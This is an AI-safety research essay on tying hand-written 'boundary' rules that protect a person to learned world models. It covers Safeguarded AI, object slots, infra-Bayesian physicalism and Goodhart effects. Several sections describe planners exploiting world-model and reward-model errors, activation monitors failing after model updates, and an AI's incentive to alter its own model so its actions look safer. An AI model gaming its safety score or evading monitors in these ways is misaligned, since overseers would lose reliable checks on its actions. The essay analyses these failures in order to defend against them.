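davidad wants people to help write the model. In his dialogue with Lakin, he said his main intention is for people to take part in creating the "object-level ontology", which lists the actual things in the model, such as the woman, the lamp and the kettle. He was less sure how boundaries should come in. One option is to build them into the meta-ontology, the basic vocabulary that determines what kinds of thing such a list can contain. A modeller would then declare that the woman has an interior, senses and actions, much as a programmer declares that a variable is a number. davidad hoped this would make a model more likely to include people, and other beings that matter morally, among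 its entities. The other option is a neutral vocabulary of causes and effects, with boundaries identified afterwards as a layer of interpretation. He thought this might be just as easy.

The neutral option still requires a search for boundaries, but the search is easier because it only has to group the written variables, without considering mixtures of them. The built-in option needs no search, but the declaration can be wrong. If the modeller declares that nothing reaches the woman's brain except through her senses, the model will show zero infiltration even if her tea is drugged.

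### Where learning comes back in

davidad is also the first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper about systems with three parts. A world model predicts the effects of what the AI does, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the AI meets the specification or limits the probability that it doesn't. Any such proof holds only relative to the world model. The paper ranks world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked:

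| Level | World model | What it could be in the household |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | assumptions hidden in the training data |
| 1 | a trained black-box simulator | the network with its few thousand unlabelled numbers |
| 2 | a learned generator of causal models, tested on whether it gives enough credence to models that people have written | a system that should find a doctor's model of sedation plausible |
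| 3 | causal models, perhaps machine-made, that human experts have fully audited | a model that a doctor and an engineer have checked line by line |
| 4 | models proved to be sound simplifications of physics | a model of the woman's body derived from physical laws |
| 5 | none, because the specification covers every possible world | a rule that holds whatever the house is like |

davidad's plan would reach level 3 if experts audited the whole model. A separate scale ranks specifications, and one of its middle levels closely resembles a boundary definition with a grounding map. Its top layer is written in logic, but it uses neural networks to connect some human concepts to physical states, and nobody has to interpret those networks.

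Even a model written entirely by hand needs learning, first of all for perception. Suppose a doctor and an engineer write a household model with variables for which room the woman is in, whether she is awake, and how much of a drug is in her blood. A trained network would still have to set these variables from camera images.

But this network has an easier task than a grounding map, which is the greatest advantage of writing the model by hand. It only has to interpret current sensor readings, because the written model then predicts the future in its own variables. The network never has to interpret a predicted state unlike anything in the training data.

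Engineers can also test the perception network separately, for example by comparing its output with a nurse's notes, or add a second sensor. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if two redundant components each fail at most once in n cases, and their failures are independent, both fail together at most once in n² cases. If two such components, a camera and a pressure sensor in the bed, are each wrong once in 1,000 times about whether the patient is lying there, both are wrong about once in a million times. Two networks trained on the same photographs would be much less independent.

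Learning also returns when people fit the model's parameters to data. Let d be the amount of sedative in the woman's blood, and suppose the written model is

d(t+1) = 0.5 d(t) + c × dose(t)

movement(t) = 10 − k d(t) + noise

If the data include only doses and movement, they determine the product of c and k but not each one separately. Halving c and doubling k halves every value of d and leaves the predicted movements unchanged. A rule that d must stay below 2 would then allow twice as much sedative. One blood test would fix the scale, but somebody has to notice that the test is needed. Fitted variables can also acquire wrong meanings while still satisfying the rules, as in reasoning shortcuts.

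We would still need data if our physics were better. Dalrymple and colleagues note that even a perfect model of physical dynamics isn't enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells.

Finally, an AI may draft the model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having language models write it as probabilistic programs. People might be able to read these by default if the language models learned from human code. Dalrymple and colleagues expect predictive accuracy to be one of the main difficulties. Auditors would have to check that a variable named "interior" covers the woman's interior, and like labellers, they could overlook a compound they had never heard of.

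### What Safeguarded AI has built

davidad's programme at ARIA originally planned to put much of this into practice. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024) proposed that people and frontier AI together build a "gatekeeper", an AI that would fully understand the real-world consequences of another AI agent and keep it within agreed limits. In one part of the programme, ARIA wanted frontier AI to help experts build mathematical models of complex real-world systems.

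ARIA has since cancelled that part and moved its £18 million to tools for modelling and verification, because AI was advancing faster than expected. It also dropped a planned funding call for systems that combine software with physical processes. Its eight newest projects, with £22 million in funding, test whether AI can help prove that software and hardware are secure.

The programme's work on world models now focuses mainly on the language for writing them. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the theory teams intend to produce a single, dissertation-length definition of languages for world models and specifications. The 2026 thesis uses davidad's term "meta-ontology" for a common base on which modellers could combine differential equations, Markov processes and other formalisms. This approach is closer to his neutral option, since the thesis doesn't set out to define boundaries around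 people.

The planned specifications could still be useful for a boundary rule. They could limit the probability of a harmful outcome relative to what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. A boundary rule needs a similar comparison to count only the infiltration the AI adds.

Some teams have also built models of particular domains. One, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built a library and mathematical models of the processes involved. This is a good example of an ontology made with people in the loop, but supply chains suit the method because the people who run them already have names and records for orders, batches and warehouses. Nobody keeps comparable records of a woman's interior.

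ARIA expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully. It also wants tools that check incoming observations against the model while a system is running. If the woman fell asleep at noon and the model had assigned that almost no probability, such a tool could raise an alarm, but only after she was asleep, and it might not identify the cause. The programme is due to end in late 2027, and the tools are still in development.

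### Can a readable model predict people?

A model simple enough to read may be too inaccurate to use. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both interpretable and highly accurate, and add that such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence.

They propose to keep the model readable by making it nondeterministic. It would list what a person might do without giving probabilities, and the verifier would check the specification for every possibility. If the AI offers the woman tea, for example, she may accept, refuse or ignore it, and the plan has to be safe in all three cases.

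This works less well for infiltration, which can't be calculated without probabilities. A verifier would have to find the highest infiltration among all the behaviours the model allows. If the model allows the brain to follow the lamp directly, that maximum is at least 0.47 bits, the value in the earlier wire example, before the AI has done anything. If the modeller excludes such behaviours, they are assuming the boundary that the rule was supposed to check.

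A modeller could instead assume that the boundary starts intact and list the ways of getting past it, such as swallowing, inhaling and injection. The verifier would reject any plan in which the AI uses one of these without permission. This would catch the compound in the humidifier even if nobody knew what it did, provided the model represents her inhaling it. People know the routes into a body much better than they know every substance that might enter through them. But the list would then provide most of the protection, and the formula for infiltration would add little.

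The range of allowed behaviours also can't be too broad or too narrow. If the model allows that any sudden noise might make the woman fall downstairs, the verifier will stop the AI from telling her a joke. But the proof doesn't cover any real reaction that the model leaves out.

Small errors accumulate as well. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a specification proved for n steps holds in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With one step a minute and an ε of one in 10,000, this lower bound is about 87% for a day but only 36% for a week. The true probability may be much higher, since many errors don't affect safety, but the proof doesn't show that.

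Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that an AI able to carry out dangerous, complicated plans reliably would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This is a reasonable argument that accurate models can exist, but it doesn't show that people could read them, because an accurate model could be a trained network whose concepts nobody chose. They also reply that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a written model at least makes them explicit. This second reply is more persuasive, but explicit assumptions help only if people can tell which ones are wrong.

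A mixed system may be the best compromise, and Dalrymple and colleagues allow for one. The household AI could use a trained network to predict conversations and an audited model for anything that might enter the woman's body. This suits a boundary rule because it permits influence through the senses. The audited model would only have to predict whether the AI's plan puts something in her tea, not whether she laughs at a joke.

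### Slots for objects

Another approach is to give a network separate places for entities and let training fill them. An object-centric world model has a number of slots, each of which is a list of numbers meant to represent one object. The standard method for filling them works roughly as follows:

1. An encoder divides a video frame into patches and describes each patch by a list of numbers.
2. The slots compete for the patches. If a patch of the woman's sleeve has a matching score of 2 with one slot and 0 with the only other slot, the first gets about 88% of the patch and the second 12%.
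3. Each slot is updated from a weighted average of the patches it won, and the competition repeats a few times.
4. A decoder reconstructs the frame, or the encoder's description of it, from the slots. Training adjusts the whole system to improve the reconstruction.
5. A second network learns to predict the next slots from the present ones.

*Slot-MPC* (2026) uses such a model for planning. The system predicts future slots for a sequence of actions, then adjusts the actions to bring the predicted slots closer to those of a goal image. It solved long tasks that were difficult for models without slots, and the slots made planning more efficient. So dividing a model into objects doesn't have to make it less useful.

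People can inspect slots to some extent, because attention maps show which parts of an image each slot covers. *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) compares the maps for predicted slots with those for slots inferred from what really happened. In the examples shown, the predictions were correct except near the end of one sequence.

Whether a slot holds a person depends on the training objective. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (2026) builds on a system whose encoder, VideoSAUR, learns partly by predicting how patches will match those in later frames. This favours grouping patches that move together, so a woman in a wheelchair might share a slot with the chair. The paper measures how well the slots separate objects over whole videos, because following the same object consistently matters more for a world model than outlining it exactly in every frame.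 A high score would be good evidence that a slot follows the woman, but not that it contains anything about her health.

Some slots contain very little. The model in *SCOUT* (2026) predicts how far each object moves, whether it moves and whether the prediction is physically valid. It doesn't explicitly represent which way an object is facing. That suits the rigid objects it was designed for, but it would represent a person only as a moving position. SCOUT also has "hallucinated" slots that match no real object, and the model is trained to predict that these stay still. If engineers used the same scheme for the household, the model could make the same prediction for a sleeping woman, a sedated woman and an empty slot.

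Even a slot that represents the woman well would combine her interior, senses and actions, so a boundary test couldn't distinguish light from a sedative. If the imperfect eye from the earlier example shares a slot with her brain, the state of a lamp just switched on or off at random provides about 0.53 bits of information about the slot's next state. The test would count this as infiltration even though the light reached her only through her eye.

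Slots therefore reduce the labelling needed to identify the woman, perhaps to a single label assigning slot 3 to her. But people would still need a grounding map to divide the contents of slot 3 into V, A and P, and the map would have to work on predicted slots as well as current ones.

### Definitions over computations

In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel (2021) define what an agent values in terms of which computations the universe runs, so they don't have to choose any physical variables. A person would then be a computation, whatever atoms or fields turn out to run it.

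This requires a way to determine which computations a physical world runs. Kosoy and Appel call this the bridge transform. Each member of a set Γ is a "computational universe", a list of answers to every computation under consideration, and each member of a set Φ is a possible physical universe. The transform takes in beliefs about pairs (γ, φ), that is, about which answers go with which physical universes. It returns beliefs about triples (γ, α, φ), where α is the set of computational universes that the physical facts don't rule out. A belief about triples is allowed only if it stays consistent with the original beliefs when γ is replaced with any other member of α.

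*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Ogren, 2025) illustrates this with 7 × 9. If the answer is 63 in every member of α, the universe has computed 7 × 9 somewhere, perhaps on a calculator, in somebody's head or by arranging 63 objects in a grid. If the answer is 16 in one member and 42 in another, nothing physical depends on it, so the computation hasn't run.

The bridge transform can also return a probability. Suppose a program computes whether the woman would accept an offer of tea, and the kettle has a 90% chance of boiling if the program's answer is yes and a 20% chance if it is no. These probabilities differ by 70 percentage points. If nothing else is known, the bridge transform returns a probability of at most 30% that the program isn't running.

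The beliefs have to leave the program's answer open without assigning probabilities to the possible answers. The "infra-Bayesian" part of the theory allows this by using a set of probability distributions instead of one and planning for the worst of them. With ordinary probabilities, Kosoy explains, the transform more or less implies that every program is always running.

Kosoy says the theory solves ontology identification by asserting that facts about computations are the correct ontology. Each hypothesis can use its own physics, but after the transform all hypotheses concern the same computations. To define Yudkowsky's diamond maximiser, for example, a programmer would choose a theory of physics in which "diamond" has a clear meaning. A history containing diamonds would then count as real if the universe runs the computation that simulates that history under the chosen theory. Kosoy and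 Appel leave open what to do if the theory involves chance. They suggest treating human values similarly, using a "theory of people" implicit in our brains. Somebody would have to write that theory down or have a machine learn it.

The original transform could show that a program was running but could never show that one wasn't. An agent using it therefore could never treat extra computations as harmful, and had to treat the destruction of everything as the worst possible outcome. A rule against creating a suffering mind wouldn't fit this framework. Ogren presents a version, which he credits to Kosoy, that removes the restriction. But in this version, making the input beliefs more specific can add possibilities to the output. In one of Ogren's examples, complete ignorance about how computations relate to physics becomes certainty that the two are unconnected. That would be dangerous in a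 safety rule, because an AI that knew nothing about the woman could conclude that nobody was there.

Even a correct transform returns every computation that is running, so the AI would still need a way to pick out the woman. Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) outlines a still-informal method. The AI would use a measure of how agent-like a program is to select the agents among the running computations. It would start up in a room with its user, where each can observe what the other does. No other agent should have such a short causal loop with the AI so early in its history, so the AI could identify the user by this loop. Kosoy warns that the threshold for counting as an agent must be right and that the room mustn't contain any other agents, which might include the woman's cat.

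Kosoy wants to identify the user so that the AI can infer her goals from her policy and pursue them better than she could. That is a form of value learning, which a boundary rule was meant to avoid. The detection method might still help such a rule, but it would identify the woman's decision-making rather than her body. The transform also doesn't distinguish a computation in her brain from the same computation in a computer. A rule that only required her computation to keep running might therefore let the AI harm her body as long as the AI ran a copy of her elsewhere.

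People can check the theory's definitions and proofs without trusting a trained network, but they can't yet test it in a working system. Ogren considers the lack of a learning theory the biggest gap. Kosoy's outline specifies what the AI should optimise but gives no practical algorithm for optimising it. The theory also doesn't explain how to apply the transform to an existing network. For the household AI, somebody would have to extract the possible physical histories from its activations and work out how those histories would differ if the woman's program gave other answers.

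## What happens when plans are selected by the mapped definition

Nearly every way of connecting a boundary definition to a world model requires learning something, whether the map, a perception network or the model's parameters. This invites the objection that a hand-written rule ends up with the weakness it was meant to avoid, since a learned map, like values learned from examples, may fail in situations the examples don't cover. The objection is most serious when an AI uses the mapped definition to choose between plans, because searching for the plan that looks safest partly selects for plans whose safety the map overstates.

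### Errors in the rule, the map and the model

If the household AI wrongly rates a plan as safe, the error can be in any of three places.

| Where the error is | Example | What would correct it |
|---|---|---|
| the definition | the AI throws away all the woman's food, and infiltration stays low | a better rule |
| the map | the world model represents a foreign compound in her blood, but the map counts it as part of her | better labels |
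| the world model | the model doesn't predict that she will absorb the compound | better data about compounds |

A classifier trained directly on labelled violations merges the definition and the map into one network. If it makes a mistake, engineers can't easily tell whether it learned the wrong definition or applied the right one to the wrong things. When the definition is a separate formula, they can correct either the definition or the map and keep the other.

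Tests on typical situations measure how large the map's errors usually are. But a planner compares many plans and keeps the one with the best score, so it is more likely to keep a plan whose score is too high.

### The best of a thousand plans

Suppose each plan has a true safety value, which is higher for safer plans, and the AI sees only a score equal to that value plus the map's error. True safety and the error are independent, and each is normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The error therefore averages zero over plans picked at random.

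Suppose the AI scores 1,000 plans and picks the one with the highest score. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, and the highest of 1,000 normal draws is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score is about 4.6 on average. Safety and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, so each accounts for about 2.3 of the winning score. The chosen plan is much safer than average, but its actual safety is only about half its score.

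Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula. When both means are zero,

expected true safety = score × Var(safety) / (Var(safety) + Var(error))

Halving the standard deviation of the error lowers the winning score to about 3.6 but raises the winning plan's true safety to about 2.9. A more accurate map therefore makes the selected plan safer, and with normally distributed errors, a longer search does too.

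Normal distributions make very large errors extremely rare. Suppose instead that errors are at least 0.5 in size, equally often too high and too low, and exceed a size x with probability 1/(4x²). An error twice as large is then only four times as rare. The median size is 0.71, close to the 0.67 of the normal case, and three times in four a test on thirty typical plans would contain no error larger than 5. But the results of a search are completely different:

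| Map error | Plans compared | Typical top score | Average true safety of the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| normal | 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| normal | 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| heavy-tailed | 1,000 | 13 | 0.3 |
| heavy-tailed | 1,000,000 | 425 | below 0.01 |

When errors are heavy-tailed, the plan chosen from a million candidates is less safe than one chosen from a thousand, and hardly safer than one picked at random.

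*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this for a rule that accepts any option whose score exceeds a threshold. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the error in the score is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true value of the accepted options back to what it was without selection. If the error's tail is light enough and the true value has no upper limit, that average grows without bound as the threshold rises.

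Selecting plans by the mapped definition can also be worse than not selecting at all. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising a measure is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that the measure's error is independent of the true value. It gives an example in which the largest errors occur where the true value is smallest, so optimising the measure drives the true value to its minimum. A boundary map could plausibly have errors of this kind, because plans that work through influences nobody has thought of are more likely to be violations, and a map that behaves like a human simulator is also more likely to misjudge them.

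It is unclear which kind of tail a real boundary map would have. Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, networks trained to predict how much people will like a text, and found that their scores were consistent with light tails. They warn that the errors are probably not independent of the true value.

### Planners that exploit learned models

Experiments with robots and simulated agents show the effect. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) studied planning with published world models that predict features of future camera images. In one task, an agent has to go through a door between two rooms. The planner samples 300 action sequences and keeps the 30 whose predicted outcomes are closest to the goal. It then samples new sequences similar to those and repeats this for 30 rounds.

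Tian and colleagues executed the current plan after every round. The success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. Meanwhile, the model predicted that the plans were getting closer and closer to the goal.

The researchers traced the failures to a mistake in the training data. In the images, the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions recorded only one. The model learned both rates, and its validation error was still normal. The planner then found plans with oversized actions that worked only because of the mismatch. When the researchers corrected the positions and trained the model further, success after 30 rounds rose to 82%.

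In seven of 13 combinations of world model, task and planner, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier round had solved, while in the other six it failed on at most 8%. The models' predictions did little to identify failing plans. On the door task, the predicted distance to the goal distinguished failing plans from successful ones barely better than chance (AUROC 0.51). Measures of how unusual the predicted future looked did little better.

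The model's prediction errors matter for a boundary rule even if the map is perfect, because the map only interprets the future the model predicts. If the planner finds a plan for which the model wrongly predicts that the woman will be unharmed, the map will correctly classify the predicted woman as unharmed.

One remedy is to let the planner fail and train the model on the failures. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a planner exploited a model that predicted successful grasps when the robot's arm had missed the cube. Retraining on the planner's own attempts raised success in the harder setting from 83.4% to 88.6%, and from 66.6% to 84.8% with a second world model. It remains unclear when the exploitation will recur. A household AI can't safely use this remedy to learn about violations, because it would first have to commit some. Another approach is to consider only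 plans close to familiar behaviour. *Back on Track* (2026) reports that this reduces exploitation but doesn't eliminate it.

A more powerful planner doesn't always exploit a model more. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared gradient-based planners with sampling-based ones. All of them overestimated reward by nearly the same amount. At the shortest planning horizon, the overestimate ranged only from 2.05 to 2.19. The paper attributes it to how the value estimate was trained.

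Theory also gives a reason to expect some exploitable errors. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the true order is the reverse. It proves that if the set of policies is rich enough, every imperfect model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly or rates them all the same. The theorem doesn't imply that a planner will find a misranked pair or that the loss will be large. The paper also derives a planning horizon within which reversals above a chosen size can't occur, which supports keeping plans short.

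### Over-optimised rewards

A learned reward resembles a mapped boundary score, because in both cases an optimiser relies on a network's judgement of what people want. Gao and colleagues measured the effect in 2022 by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They generated 100,000 comparisons with it, trained smaller "proxy" models on them, and then chose responses by the proxy's score. The original model's score at first rose and then fell. When they picked the best of n responses, the curve followed

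R(d) = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the selected responses and the unselected ones, and α and β depend on the proxy. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β). Larger proxies trained on more data gave better results.

The normal-distribution example above can't produce this decline, because true safety always rises with the score in that example. Gao and colleagues point out that either the errors in their experiment had a different distribution or something besides independent noise contributed to the decline.

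Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much more data helps. Their judge had 70 billion parameters and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000 and picked the best of up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. The peak improvement grew in line with √log M, a quantity that rises by only about 40% over that 500-fold increase in data. (For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well.)

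In their theory, the amount of data also limits how much the system should search. The KL divergence from the unselected responses should be no more than roughly the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons. The exact figures may not carry over to a map trained on labels for organs and furniture. But if the general pattern holds, engineers should limit the planner's search according to the number of labels used to train the map, and shouldn't expect more labels alone to make an unlimited search safe.

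### When the model keeps learning

A map can also become wrong because the network beneath it changes. If the household AI keeps learning, the numbers that used to represent the woman's eyes may come to represent something else.

An early method for carrying a goal from one model to another comes from de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. The agent starts with a model that its programmers understand, in which they have given every state a utility. It then adopts a more accurate model with different states. De Blanc looks for a function φ that translates each new state into probabilities over the old ones, so that the utility of a new state is the average utility of the old states it corresponds to. He finds φ as follows:

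1. Translate a state of the new model into the old model using φ.
2. Use the old model to predict the result of an action.
3. Translate the result back with a second function and compare it with the new model's own prediction.
4. Do the same in the other direction, and also compare what the two models predict the sensors will show.
5. Adjust both functions to make the total mismatch, measured by KL divergence, as small as possible.

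His test used an agent that believes its corridor has four cells. The agent can sense whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. In the best of ten runs, φ matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one and divided the new middle cell almost equally between the two old middle cells, so the agent still goes to the right end.

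This goal was easy to translate because the right end is recognisable in both models. If the rule had instead forbidden the second cell from the left, the same φ would make the new middle cell about half forbidden, which doesn't determine whether the agent may enter it. A finer model of the woman's skin could create many such cases where a boundary rule has to be precise. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and says it isn't computationally practical for large models. The method also needs an initial model that people understand, which a trained network doesn't provide.

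Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, separates changes in a model's level of detail from changes in context. Matching two models could help with the first kind, but it is less clear how it would help with the second. A hand on the woman's arm may be part of a medical examination or an assault, and a more detailed model of the hand won't show which.

Recent experiments on language models measure how quickly a fixed readout becomes outdated. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two models to detect properties such as harmful requests and private information, then updated the models without changing the probes. After fine-tuning (further training on new data), the probes' AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. After quantization, which only stores the model's numbers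 less precisely, AUROC fell by that much in about 2% of cases. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found that the performance of probes on a model still in training fell to nearly chance within 1,500 further steps.

Other results are much better. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) tested probes for harmful requests on later versions of four models. The direction separating harmful from harmless requests had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUROC on the main test changed by no more than 0.03. In a second test, however, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful, so part of what transferred was sensitivity to how a request sounds. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found that ordinary probes on one model lost 8 to 10 points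 out of 100 after fine-tuning, while probes that locate each input relative to a set of reference examples lost fewer than five.

Outdated probes are often easy to repair without new labels. Engineers can run the old and new versions of the model on the same inputs and fit a transformation between their activations. This repaired all 111 outdated cases in Duan's test and restored performance in all nine of Dingeto's. It would greatly reduce the work needed to update a boundary map. But a transformation fitted to ordinary inputs could still be wrong for the unusual plans a planner tends to select. Dingeto also notes that realignment restores access only to what the model stores, which may not be the right content. As the cable example showed, a small change in a model's predictions can completely change its natural latents, and then there may be nothing to realign.

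*Low impact agency* (2023) points out that if an AI calculates its safety score using its own world model, it has an incentive to change the model so that its actions appear safer. Engineers could freeze the model and the map together, but then the AI couldn't learn about a new medicine or a new person in the house.

### What writing the rule by hand still changes

These problems also affect a fully learned boundary, and a hand-written criterion has advantages over it, the most basic being that there is less to learn. People only have to label what belongs to V, A, P and E, not what counts as a violation, so the labels should contain fewer mistakes and the map should have smaller errors.

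But smaller errors in the map don't always produce small errors in the score. Infiltration depends on all four variables at once, and mixing the lamp with the eye was enough to create 0.18 bits of infiltration. A map with few concepts can also have heavy-tailed errors.

The formula also lets engineers check a map without examples of violations, which a violation classifier alone does not. If a map assigns the woman's eyes to the environment, switching on a lamp will register as infiltration even when nobody has interfered with her. The engineers would then know that the map is wrong.

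Tian and colleagues found evidence that such consistency checks can work. They trained a small network to estimate, from two consecutive predicted states, the sum of the actions between them. The planner then penalised plans whose actions didn't match this estimate. On the door task, the check raised success after 30 rounds from 39% to 76%, although the faulty positions were still in the training data. After 60 rounds, success with the check was only 65%, so a long enough search may find plans that pass the check and still fail. Consistency checks are also weaker for boundary maps because some wrong maps pass perfectly, such as one that treats the total warmth of two rooms as a person.

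People can also inspect a written rule. Before the AI acts, they can discover that the definition permits destroying someone's food and add another rule. If a plan involving the humidifier has a suspiciously low infiltration score, they can check which variable the map put the compound in. Inspection makes errors in the definition much easier to find, and some errors in the map too. It doesn't help if the world model has no representation of the compound, or if nobody thinks to look.

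The last advantage depends on how the AI uses the score. Infiltration can't fall below zero, so a plan gains nothing by appearing safer than perfectly safe. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded score prevents the catastrophic form of Goodhart's law. But a plan with a serious violation that the map misses completely can score zero, the same as a harmless plan, and the AI will then choose between them based on whatever else it is optimising.

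The rule is therefore better used as a veto than as a target, as in latent safety filters. The AI chooses plans for their usefulness and rejects those with too much infiltration. Suppose it considers 1,000 plans, 100 of which are violations, and the veto independently catches each violation 99% of the time without rejecting any harmless plan. If violations are no more useful than other plans, the AI chooses a violation only about 0.1% of the time, compared with 10% without the veto. But if every violation is more useful than every harmless plan, the AI chooses a violation whenever at least one gets through, which happens 63% of the time. So a veto protects the woman well when the AI is watering her plants, but much less well when its task is to get her to agree to something.

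A fully learned classifier can also serve as a veto, so this benefit doesn't come from writing the rule by hand. A veto also doesn't remove the underlying danger of a very capable optimiser. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective over outcomes will cause a catastrophe unless its designers specify an impractically large amount of information about what they want. This applies whether people write the objective or a network learns it. "Do the task, but keep infiltration below this limit" is still an objective over outcomes, because the AI calculates infiltration from predicted consequences.

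Marklund and colleagues also prove that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable results. Engineers could apply this to a boundary rule by having the AI consider fewer plans, or by taking its proposals from a system trained to imitate human carers. *CriticJEPA* (2026) offers some practical support for separating the proposing of plans from the judging of them. It improved a robot planner by changing how the system generates and judges plans, without changing the learned dynamics, and its subtitle describes world models as better critics than optimisers. If the proposals come from ordinary human behaviour, few of them should be violations, and the planner won't be searching for violations the map misses.
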